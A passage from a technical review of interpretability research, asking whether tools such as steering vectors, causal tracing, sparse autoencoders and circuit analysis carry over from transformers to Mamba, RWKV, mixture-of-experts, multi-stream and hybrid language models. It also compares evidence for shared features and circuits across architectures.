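Changing the state proved harder than reading it. Wang and Reid first asked the models to name a member of a category, such as a country, and edited the state to replace one answer with another. The new answer reached the top five predictions in 65 per cent of trials on Mamba-1, 77 per cent on Mamba-2 and 91 per cent on Mamba-3. They then edited a concept that the model had to reason from. For example, if the edit replaces Einstein with Newton and the question asks for a first name, the answer should become "Isaac". State edits produced the intended answer in 1 of 90 trials on Mamba-1, 2 on Mamba-2 and 16 on Mamba-3, compared with 1 in 90 with no edit. On Mamba-3, editing the residual stream as well reduced the 16 successes to none. The unedited models answered no more than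 27 of the 90 original questions correctly, so their limited ability may account for part of the failure.

Sparse autoencoders needed more redesign, although they work as before on the residual stream. Few ready-made dictionaries exist for recurrent models. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used a public dictionary for a small Pythia transformer but had to train one for Mamba-130m, because no robust public version existed. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) likewise describes a richer set of tools for transformers than for state-space models.

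The state poses a further difficulty because, in several recent designs, each token adds a matrix to it, the product of a key and a value. The entries in a standard dictionary are vectors, so they cannot replace such an update. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) uses a dictionary whose entries are products of two vectors. The main tests used a model with 0.8 billion parameters whose layers include Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design. At 92 per cent of 4,851 positions, replacing an update with its best-matching entry changed the model's predictions less than deleting it did. In a small Mamba-2 model, the figure was 88 per cent.

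Beating deletion is a modest standard, and the method did not scale well. In a 4-billion-parameter version of the main model, replacement did no better than chance. Dictionaries trained from different random seeds shared fewer than 1 per cent of their entries. Young also used the dictionary to steer the output of the larger-scale model family, but the same edits failed on Mamba-2. To Young's knowledge, this was the first steering of a recurrent cache, although Paulo and colleagues had steered the states of Mamba and RWKV two years earlier.

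In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried a cruder intervention that needs no dictionary. They looked for places where Mamba-130M forces information through too narrow a channel. They decomposed each layer's parameters into sparsely used parts and chose layer 20, where the entropy of those parts' contributions peaked. They used hidden-attention weights only afterwards, to define the components within that layer. Multiplying activations there by 2 or 5, and applying the same procedure to other models, raised benchmark scores by an average of 8 per cent across seven models. It is less clear how precisely they had located a bottleneck. The procedure amplified 590 of the layer's 768 components, and in one of the paper's own checks, on a test of instruction following, steering layer 20 did not change accuracy.

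### Which methods carried over

| Method | What it needs | What happened on recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors, linear probes | Residual stream | Worked unchanged |
| Logit and tuned lens | Layers that normalise their input and add to the stream | Worked unchanged; tuned lenses need training for each model |
| Causal tracing | States that researchers can save and restore | Worked unchanged |
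| Rank-one fact editing | A matrix that acts as a memory | Worked after a search for the right matrix |
| Jacobian lens | Derivatives | Worked on the stream; an extension to the state found more |
| Relevance propagation | A rule for each type of component | Needed new rules for three components |
| Attention maps and knockout | Weights between pairs of tokens | Needed weights rebuilt from the state equations |
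| Sparse autoencoders on the state | Dictionary entries shaped like the state's updates | Needed a new design; failed on a larger model |
| Study of individual attention heads | A modest number of separate heads | No direct counterpart in Mamba |

The methods that needed no change mostly use the residual stream, so their success is weak evidence that they would work on an architecture without one. There is even less evidence about large models. Pure Mamba models were still so small in 2026 that Wang and Reid worked with ones of 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, and much recent development has gone into hybrid models.

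Researchers describe most transformer circuits, including the induction head, in terms of attention heads. Mamba has too many channels for each one to serve as the equivalent of a head. Paulo and colleagues did not try circuit methods, so their results don't show whether a recurrent model performs the same computations with different parts.

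## Whether different architectures learn the same features and circuits

Researchers can reuse a method that runs on a new architecture, but they still have to find out what the new model has learned, unless it has learned much the same things as the old one. The universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues proposed for image networks in *Zoom In*, is that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits.

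The weak form of the hypothesis is that different models have similar features, and the strong form adds that they use similar circuits to compute with them. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate questions, and the answers can differ. A transformer and a recurrent model might both have a feature for names that have already appeared in the text, even if one computes it with attention heads and the other with its recurrent state. A researcher who knew the transformer could then guess which feature to look for in the recurrent model, but would still have to work out where to find it.

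### Ways of measuring similarity

The simplest measure is the correlation between activations. A researcher runs the same text through two models and records how strongly a neuron in each one responds to every token. If a and b are the two lists of responses, their correlation is

ρ = E[(a − μ_a)(b − μ_b)] / (σ_a σ_b)

where E is the average over tokens, μ is a neuron's mean response and σ its standard deviation. A value of 1 means that the neurons rise and fall together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Neurons in different models have no natural pairing, so researchers usually take each neuron in the first model and keep its highest correlation with any neuron in the second.

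The same calculation works for sparse-autoencoder features, which helps when architectures differ. Mamba, for example, has no close counterpart to a transformer's feed-forward neurons, but both models have a residual stream that an autoencoder can break into features. However, autoencoder training is partly random, which adds differences unrelated to the models.

Correlated features in two models respond to the same text, but the models may use them differently. To compare their use, researchers have to intervene on both models, for example by activation patching, and check whether the outputs change in the same way. This is slower than measuring correlation and usually covers one task at a time.

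### Two copies of the same model

Two training runs of the same architecture produce different models, so a comparison across architectures needs that difference as a baseline. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, using five independently trained copies of GPT-2 Small, a transformer. They recorded neuron activations on 5 million tokens and matched each neuron to the one in another copy whose activations correlated with it most. They then randomly rotated the other copy's layer, which blends its neurons together, and subtracted the best correlation found after the rotation from the original one. The result, called excess correlation, reflects agreement between individual neurons rather than between whole layers.

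Nandan and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. After 300,000 training steps, 5.7 per cent of GPT-2's neurons qualified. The figure was 11.3 per cent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4 per cent with a threshold of 0.6. Setting the universal neurons' outputs to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer. The researchers also report that removing all the other neurons, about 94 per cent of the total, had little effect. But the methods section mentions control neurons, so the comparison may have used a smaller group.

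Circuits can be hard to identify even within one model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five transformers. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated every component's effect on the answer and kept the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. These shared components made up a median of 88.6 per cent of an example's circuit when the components were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, but 3.9 per cent when they were individual neurons.

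Circuits made of larger components were consistent across examples, but they were also similar across tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Neuron circuits were far more specific to their tasks. Researchers who compare architectures using only larger components could therefore find "shared circuits" for almost any task.

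The choice of method also had a surprisingly large effect on which circuits were found. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. Two methods of estimating effects, applied to the same task in the same model, produced circuits with an overlap of 0.23. One of those methods, applied to two different tasks, produced circuits with an overlap of 0.56. If researchers study a transformer with one method and Mamba with another, the circuits may differ because of the methods.

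Transformers from different developers are alike in some ways and different in others. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, on 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, such as loops. For each construct, Wilam found the neurons that were active in every prompt containing it, then excluded those that were also active when the construct's keyword appeared outside its normal role, for example in a comment. The share of neurons that remained indicates how much of the response is to the construct itself and not just the keyword.

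The two models ranked the constructs similarly by this share, with a correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the share peaked at around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that a list of concepts from one model is a useful guide to another, but that any result tied to a particular layer has to be worked out again for each model. Two models are too few to show whether training data, design or chance caused the difference in depth.

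### Features in transformers, Mamba and RWKV

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, made the most direct comparison of features across architectures. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, with Mamba-130M, which has 24. The models differ in little else, with the same training text, tokenizer and residual stream width (768 dimensions). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of each model. They then ran 1 million tokens through both models and found each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature.

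The average between Mamba and Pythia was 0.74. Wang and colleagues also calculated two baselines. The average was 0.76 between two Pythia models with different random seeds, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Of the 0.26 by which Mamba falls short of a perfect match, 0.19 appears when only the autoencoder training changes, changing the model's seed as well adds 0.05, and changing the architecture adds only 0.02.

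Comparing Pythia's matches in Mamba with its matches in a second Pythia probably understates the effect of architecture a little, because Mamba has twice as many layers. Each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidates for its best match in Mamba and only about 295,000 in the second Pythia. Still, more than 60 per cent of features matched almost equally well in both. The matches also tended to occur at the same relative depth, so a feature from Pythia's layer 4 was most likely to have its match near Mamba's layer 8. When the researchers repeated the experiment with RWKV-169M, they got similar results with slightly lower correlations.

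More than 30 per cent of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba feature, but these were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a digit. These matches are weak evidence that the models learned the same things, because both models receive the same tokens and both residual streams start as a vector that identifies the current token. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues found that these pairs often shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples of it. Most features with correlations below 0.2 had no recognisable meaning. The features that matter most for safety, such as one for deception, would presumably be among the complex ones, which match less closely.

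Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity between individual feed-forward neurons in Pythia and the values that Mamba produces after its activation function. They cite earlier research in which 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal among transformers trained with different random seeds.

### Why the figures disagree

Sunku Mohan and colleagues give a much less encouraging figure in an appendix to their study of bottlenecks in Mamba, where they write that only 5 per cent of features are transferable between architectures. They put the similarity of activations between Mamba and a transformer at 0.78 and functional similarity at 0.23.

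| Models compared | Unit | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, separate training runs (Nandan and colleagues) | Neurons | Excess correlation above 0.5 | 5.7 per cent |
| The same models | Neurons | Excess correlation above 0.4 | 11.3 per cent |
| Pythia, different seeds (Wang and colleagues) | Autoencoder features | Average of highest correlations | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba (Wang and colleagues) | Autoencoder features | Average of highest correlations | 0.74 |
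| The same models | Autoencoder features | Highest correlation above 0.95 | Over 30 per cent |
| The same models | Neurons | Highest correlation | Almost no similarity |
| GPT-2 Small and Mamba (Sunku Mohan and colleagues) | Features | "Transferable", with no definition beside the figure | 5 per cent |

The figures measure different things. An average correlation of 0.74 does not mean that 74 per cent of features match, and the share that do depends heavily on the threshold for counting a match. The results also depend on whether neurons or autoencoder features are compared, since in the same pair of models neurons hardly match while autoencoder features match well.

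The studies also define features differently. Wang and colleagues expanded 768 dimensions into 24,576 features. The autoencoders that Sunku Mohan and colleagues describe compress 768 dimensions into 230, and a second step then fits a dictionary of 512 entries. If the 5 per cent refers to these entries, each is likely to combine many of the finer features that Wang and colleagues matched. The choice of layers can also lower a score. Wang and colleagues searched every layer for a match, whereas comparing a single pair of layers would miss matches at other depths.

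The pair of models is different too. Sunku Mohan and colleagues compared Mamba with a GPT-2 Small trained on Wikipedia text, so the two models differ in training data as well as architecture. They give no figure for two copies of the same model alongside the 5 per cent. Without it, the result cannot show how much is due to architecture, especially since Nandan and colleagues found similarly low agreement between neurons in copies of one transformer. (The same appendix gives Mamba a "universality score" of 78 per cent, but this measures how consistently its circuits respond to different kinds of text.)

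The study by Wang and colleagues is much better evidence for the weak form of the hypothesis because it includes baselines and changes little besides the architecture. But it measures only whether features respond to the same text. The functional similarity of 0.23 is a reason to check whether matching features also play the same role in their models, which correlations cannot establish.

### A circuit for repeated patterns

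Given a sequence A B … A, Mamba can predict B even though it has no attention heads. To find out how, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change spread only along chosen routes. They ran Mamba-130M on 128 random sequences for each distance they tested, from 8 to 128 tokens between the two As. In each sequence, they replaced one layer's state just before the second A with the state from a run in which a different token had followed the first A. Doing this in layer 17 lowered the score for B by about 8 to 10 points on average, compared with little more than 2 points at most in any other layer.

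Further patching showed how the information gets there:

1. Layer 17's short convolution mixes each token with the few tokens before it. At the token after B, the mixture includes both A and B.
2. The layer writes this mixture into its state, which carries it forward through the text that follows.
3. When A appears again, the model uses it to retrieve B from the state.

Wang and colleagues describe this as the same algorithm that transformers use. The convolution acts as the previous-token head, linking B to the token before it, and the state acts as the induction head, making B available when A appears again. In Trott's terms, the circuits match in function, but their parts are arranged differently. A transformer needs heads in two layers, while Mamba performs both steps mainly in layer 17.

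The timing also differs. In a transformer, the induction head copies B from B's own position, whereas Mamba writes B into its state one token later, which Wang and colleagues call the "off-by-one" pattern. They don't know why this happens, given that the convolution could already combine A and B at B's position. Replacing the input to the state at B had almost no effect, so a researcher who relied on the transformer circuit and looked only at that position would have missed the mechanism.

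This is the best evidence for the strong form across architectures, but it covers only one simple circuit in one small model and compares the two mechanisms only qualitatively. Induction is also a case where similar solutions are likely, because any model that completes an arbitrary repeated pattern has to link each token to the one before it and look up that link later.

### Working out who receives the gift

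Indirect object identification is a harder test. In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small gets about 80 per cent of such sentences right.

Researchers have mapped the circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small. At the last token, name mover heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction, while S-inhibition heads suppress "John". The circuit also includes negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the correct name, according to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025).

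Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for the corresponding circuit in a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. They made the task harder by using three names. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and then Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, so the correct next word is "Lucas". The model answered about 96 per cent of these prompts correctly.

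Several experiments pointed to layer 39. In one, the researchers replaced the input to every layer's convolution with activations from a prompt with a different answer, so that no layer could pass the relevant information between tokens. They then restored the layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until the model was right about 90 per cent of the time. They always restored layer 39 first, and layer 15 was the only other layer they needed every time.

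Layer 39 has the same off-by-one pattern as the induction circuit. Its convolution moves information about each name to the next token, and the name enters the state from there. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a smaller Mamba on a version of this task, so it does not depend on one model or one kind of problem.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also changed the model's answer by editing names inside the layer. For each name, they averaged the vectors that enter the layer's state-space step, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. This changed the model's preferred answer to the intended name more than 95 per cent of the time, which suggests that the layer represents names as directions. Averages from any one of the first three name positions also worked at the other two, but worked much less well at the last two positions, where names appear for the second time.

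Mamba thus represents a repeated name differently from a new one. This distinction could help it rule out the wrong names, as the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2, but the study did not establish how Mamba uses it. A clearer parallel is that Mamba's layer 39 delivers the relevant information only to the last token, where GPT-2's name mover heads also act.

An automated search found a sparse set of connections that could perform the task with 85 per cent accuracy, but it did not show what each connection does. The roles of layer 15 and the layers after 39 are also unclear. Circuit-finding methods therefore worked on Mamba, but the evidence that its circuit is the same as GPT-2's is only suggestive.

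### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The comparisons above involve pairs of small models. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a much broader claim, that neural networks of many kinds are converging on one way of representing the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows. The argument has five steps:

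1. Different kinds of data record the same world. A photograph and its caption are both partial records of one scene.
2. Capable models represent data in similar ways, even when their architectures and training objectives differ.
3. This similarity increases as models become larger and more capable, and it extends across kinds of data.
4. Training pushes models in this direction. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, and larger models are more likely to find the best one. Regularisation, the pressure in training that favours some solutions over others, may add to the effect.
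5. The models are therefore converging on a statistical model of the world that produced the data.

Huh and colleagues tested the second and third steps by comparing neighbours. For each input i, they found the k inputs that a model represents most similarly, N(i), and measured how far two models' lists overlap:

overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Among 78 image models with various architectures, objectives and training data, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. A second comparison gave language models captions from Wikipedia and gave image models the matching pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the image models represented as similar.

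In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer. If the combined network works well, the two networks' representations must be compatible. In one experiment, a single linear layer was enough to connect an image model to a language model, which could then answer questions about pictures.

If the hypothesis is right, some findings should transfer even to architectures that do not exist yet. But the neighbour test does not show that models share individual neurons. Rotating all of a model's vectors changes every neuron but leaves every neighbour in place, so two models could pass the test perfectly without having a single neuron in common. The test also does not examine circuits. It best supports the transfer of tools that can be mapped from one model to another, like the probes that Armstrong and colleagues carried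 between transformers.

The first and last steps are the most open to doubt. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different senses capture different information. For example, touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour. Models trained on different data may therefore never converge completely. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that, without a criterion for what a representation is about, similarity between models could be a spurious correlation. It suggests strengthening the hypothesis by examining how models use their representations in tasks.

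Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, challenged the measurements behind the third step. One common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain the two models' activations, with one row per input and each column adjusted to average zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, but unrelated data still score above 0. Two sets of random vectors score about 0.5 when they have as many dimensions as there are inputs. Wider models can therefore look more alike simply because their vectors have more dimensions. The neighbour test has much less of this problem, since chance overlap is only about 1 per cent with 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

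Depth causes a second problem because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled how inputs were matched between the models, then searched again for the highest-scoring pair of layers. They counted only similarity above what shuffled data would usually produce.

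After this correction, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained, even between language and image models, but agreement about the distances between those items did not. Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models are converging on which things are near each other, but not on a single overall structure.

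Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may have removed a real trend. They show that the rise in CKA can vanish because of how the correction treats the highest score across layers, and they consider global convergence an open question. Both sides accept that agreement about neighbours grows with model size.

*Convergence Without Understanding* found that transformers with random, untrained weights had an average CKA similarity score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Much of the similarity between transformers may therefore come from their shared design and not from what they learn about the world. A model with a different design would lack the part that comes from the architecture. The similarity that remained after training was mostly in the layers that process the input, before the layers that determine the answer. The width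 of the vectors may have inflated both scores, but that does not easily explain why the trained models scored lower.

### Neurons as the natural unit

Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders because they expected neurons to mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questions this assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that individual neurons are mostly understandable. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic researchers reached a related conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

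There is a mathematical reason why neurons might be a natural unit. A feed-forward layer applies a non-linear function f to each neuron separately. If R is a rotation that blends neurons together, then in general

f(Rx) ≠ R f(x)

so the layer computes something different if its neurons change places with blends of themselves. The residual stream has no such function acting on its individual entries. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and leave the model's behaviour essentially the same.

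This reason applies to other architectures too, because it does not depend on attention. Mamba applies a non-linear function to each channel after the convolution and another in the gate, and its convolution and recurrence also treat channels separately. RWKV's channel mixing has neurons much like those of a feed-forward layer. But the argument does not cover every part of a model. An attention head's queries and keys can rotate together without changing its scores, and the matrix-shaped states of some newer recurrent models allow a similar rotation. Finding features in those parts would still require another method.

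A separate non-linear function gives neurons a special status, but it does not guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning. InceptionV1 applies such a function, and some of its neurons still mixed unrelated meanings. Cammarata's estimate therefore may or may not hold more widely, and the obvious test is to repeat the count on Mamba's channels.

Neurons might not match from one model to another, even if they proved easy to understand in every architecture. One model could use a single neuron for dates while another had separate neurons for months and years. That would fit the low agreement between copies of GPT-2 and the near absence of matches between Pythia and Mamba. Researchers would no longer need to train a dictionary for each new model, but they would still have to work out what its neurons do.

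## Changes already under way in language models and their training

Researchers have mostly tested transfer by comparing an ordinary transformer with a purely recurrent model, usually one with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Many language models released in 2026 fit neither type. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion of them on each token. Of every four layers that move information between tokens, three are recurrent and the fourth is an attention layer that reads only selected parts of the text. The model's residual stream also has four branches instead of one.

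Barez and colleagues survey convolutional, recurrent, diffusion and mixture-of-experts models, and conclude that at least a few interpretability techniques have carried over, "with varying success". Developers are now combining several of these designs in one model.

The leading laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish most of their designs. Evidence about current architectures therefore comes mainly from open models, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders cannot check how closely the strongest closed models resemble open ones.

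### Mixture-of-experts layers

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router scores each expert, or small feed-forward network, from the token's vector x and runs only the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is

y = Σ g_i E_i(x)

where the sum covers the selected experts, E_i(x) is an expert's output and g_i is its weight from the router. Mixtral, an older open model, runs 2 of 8 experts in each layer, which allows 28 combinations. Qwen3.6-35B runs 8 of 256, which allows about 410 trillion. Barez and colleagues point out that so many possible pathways make circuits harder to find.

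Activation patching is easiest to interpret when the rest of the model performs the same computation on a changed input, and rerouting breaks that condition. Suppose a researcher patches an activation in layer 5 and measures the score for "Seattle" minus the score for "Boston". Layer 9 has two experts and runs the one with the higher router score, so the patch can change which expert runs.

| | Before the patch | After the patch | After the patch, same expert forced to run |
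|---|---|---|---|
| Router score of expert A | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Router score of expert B | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expert that runs | A | B | A |
| Direct contribution of the patch | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Contribution of layer 9 | +2.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| Total | +2.0 | −0.5 | +2.5 |

The patch lowers the total for "Seattle" by 2.5. The new activation directly raises it by 0.5, but the patch also swaps expert A for expert B, which accounts for the rest of the change. The drop therefore doesn't show that the activation itself counts against "Seattle". Both figures are correct. The drop of 2.5 is the patch's effect on the model as it normally runs, and the rise of 0.5 is its effect along the original route.

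Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured this problem in Qwen3.6 and in Gemma 4, an open model from Google. They replaced experts in up to three layers and recorded how the model's preference between two answers changed. When they forced later layers to keep their original experts, the average size of the effect was 91 per cent of its normal value in Qwen and 93 per cent in Gemma. Rerouting therefore usually matters much less than in the example above, although the average size can hide patches whose effect changes sign.

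Rerouting did far more damage to a common shortcut, which uses derivatives to predict the effect of each patch without rerunning the model. Derivatives describe smooth changes, so they miss the jump when the model switches experts. Forcing the model to use its original experts reduced the shortcut's average error by a factor of more than 200 in Qwen and almost 90 in Gemma. Sampling derivatives at 20 points instead of 5 barely helped. Xu and colleagues built a predictor that also estimates the switches, which lowered the error by 22 to 63 per cent across three sets of questions and both models. For now, it takes more computation than running the patches.

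The attention layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next probably have a similar problem. They score blocks of earlier text and read only the highest-scoring ones, so a patch could change which text a later layer reads.

Causal tracing also works on mixtures of experts, but it does not always trace factual recall to a single expert. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, corrupted factual prompts and restored parts of the model while keeping the routing fixed. In Qwen3-30B, one of the 128 experts in layer 44 accounted for 51 per cent of the recovery from restoring the whole layer. In Mixtral, the most promising expert recovered less than the other active expert did on average, and only the selected pair of experts stood out from alternatives of the same size. The models also differ in training data and much else, so the number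 of experts may not explain the contrast.

Experts might also make models easier to understand. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested 12 models on 58 concepts, using probes that could read only a few neurons. A single neuron inside an expert often identified a concept almost perfectly, whereas single neurons in ordinary feed-forward layers did much worse. The advantage grew as models used a smaller share of their experts. Part of it may come from a wider search, because Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any layer and any expert. A layer with 128 experts offers many more chances of a good result than a layer with one feed-forward network.

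Herbst and colleagues also labelled whole experts and found that they handled narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) suggests that experts are less specialized. For each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert, and grouped them by meaning. If an expert had one specialty, all its features should have fallen into one group. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups, compared with about 16.6 for features assigned at random. Experts thus seem to have some theme but many unrelated uses, much as neurons do under superposition. Herbst and colleagues labelled each expert from passages in which it was highly active, which may have shown only the most prominent of several tasks.

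Sparse autoencoders were useful for describing experts, a component that ordinary transformers lack. Descriptions based on autoencoder features predicted when an expert would be used with a score of 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on the tokens the expert usually receives.

### More than one residual stream

The methods that transferred to Mamba and RWKV without changes mostly read or edited the residual stream, and developers have begun to alter that too. In a design called hyper-connections, a model carries several streams side by side. With one row of X for each stream, a layer changes them as follows:

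X_new = R X + wᵀ F(r X)

The weights r combine the streams into one input for the layer's computation F, the weights w distribute F's output across the streams, and the matrix R mixes the streams. All three can vary from token to token. Researchers using a probe or steering vector now have to choose a stream as well as a layer.

The additive structure that made transformers convenient to study remains in a weaker form. A layer's output still contributes separately to the final streams, but researchers must multiply it by every later mixing matrix to calculate that contribution.

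Peng, Rai and colleagues note in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream. They trained a model with four streams and 781 million parameters, erased two streams at a time, and restored one of the pair. Restoring either stream 0 or stream 2 undid roughly three quarters or more of the damage from losing both, so each could largely replace the other. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82 per cent of the damage, while restoring stream 1 undid 67 per cent. Both pairs had similar representations, so this difference could not be seen from similarity alone.

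Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, studied a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and four streams. A typical layer reads from and writes to about two of them. Layers in the first half of the network read mainly from streams 0 and 1, and layers in the second half read mainly from streams 2 and 3. A probe that read the same stream at every layer could therefore miss information that the model had moved to another stream. One remedy would be to train the probe on all four streams at once, as a single vector of 16,384 numbers.

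Two of their results suggest that the extra complexity is manageable. Removing all mixing between streams in the second half of the network raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.9 per cent. Removing it in the first half raised perplexity by 41 per cent, but replacing each mixing matrix there with its average over many texts raised it by only 0.2 per cent. Researchers could probably use these averages to trace contributions through the network. The approach would need changes for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has no mixing matrix and uses a gate to control what each layer reads.

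### Hybrid models

Developers' reports show that hybrids are widely used among open models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family built mainly from Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with only a few attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the family's largest model has 550 billion parameters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters and three recurrent layers for every attention layer, the same ratio as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Purely recurrent language models have stayed small, but recurrent layers are now used in models hundreds of times larger than the Mamba models on which researchers tried interpretability tools.

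A hybrid saves memory by making most of its layers recurrent, and keeps some attention layers to retrieve exact details. Only the attention layers need a growing cache of keys and values for earlier tokens. The Qwen Team trained three 25-billion-parameter models that differed in the layers they used, and the version with recurrent layers beat the full-attention version on eight of nine benchmarks.

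The recurrent layers are often of newer kinds. Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen models use, updates its state matrix S by the rule

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + β_t k_t (v_t − α_t S_{t−1}ᵀ k_t)ᵀ

The part in brackets is the difference between the new value and the value the state already holds for that key, so the layer corrects the old entry instead of adding a second one. Researchers can still rebuild an attention map from this rule, but the weight of one token on another now depends on the keys of all the tokens between them.

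In a transformer, only attention carries information between tokens. A hybrid model also carries it through a recurrent state, so cutting an attention link leaves another route open. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested the two routes separately in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. Each model read a context, then answered a question after only the attention cache or only the recurrent state was kept. With only the cache, the models retained 64 to 98 per cent of their accuracy at looking up exact items. With only the recurrent state, they could not look up exact items at all.

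Instructions about language showed the opposite pattern. After reading "Answer only in French", a model with only the attention cache could identify French as the requested language but kept answering in English. A model with only the recurrent state answered in French. Personas also survived mainly in the recurrent state. This complicates safety research because a monitor that examined only attention might detect an instruction but not whether the model was following it.

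Erasing one route puts a model in a state it never normally reaches, which could exaggerate the difference. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the facts in the answer came from the first context and the language came from the second. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found a related division in Qwen3.5, where attention contributed more to answering questions by retrieval, while recurrent layers contributed more to general text prediction.

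Two studies of individual circuits showed that recurrent layers also help with retrieval. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, used questions with a hidden intermediate step. For example, if a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office, a model must first identify Alice to work out where the ball is. They copied the vector at the final token into the model's processing of a second story, where Alice is in the garden. The model should then output "office" if the vector held the finished answer, or "garden" if it held only the name to look up.

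In all twelve models tested, including ordinary transformers, an attention layer turned the name into the answer. In the hybrids that alternate attention and recurrent layers, recurrent layers first carried the name to that point. Nemotron-H has attention in only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens, but those 4 did 95 per cent of the conversion on one version of the task. In some hybrids, later recurrent layers could also look up facts. Writing a different fact into the memory of these layers raised the odds of the matching answer by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 in four of seven models.

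A linear probe could still detect "Alice" after the conversion in all twelve models, even in hybrids where the name no longer had any usable effect on the answer. In hybrids, as in other models, probes can detect information that the model does not use.

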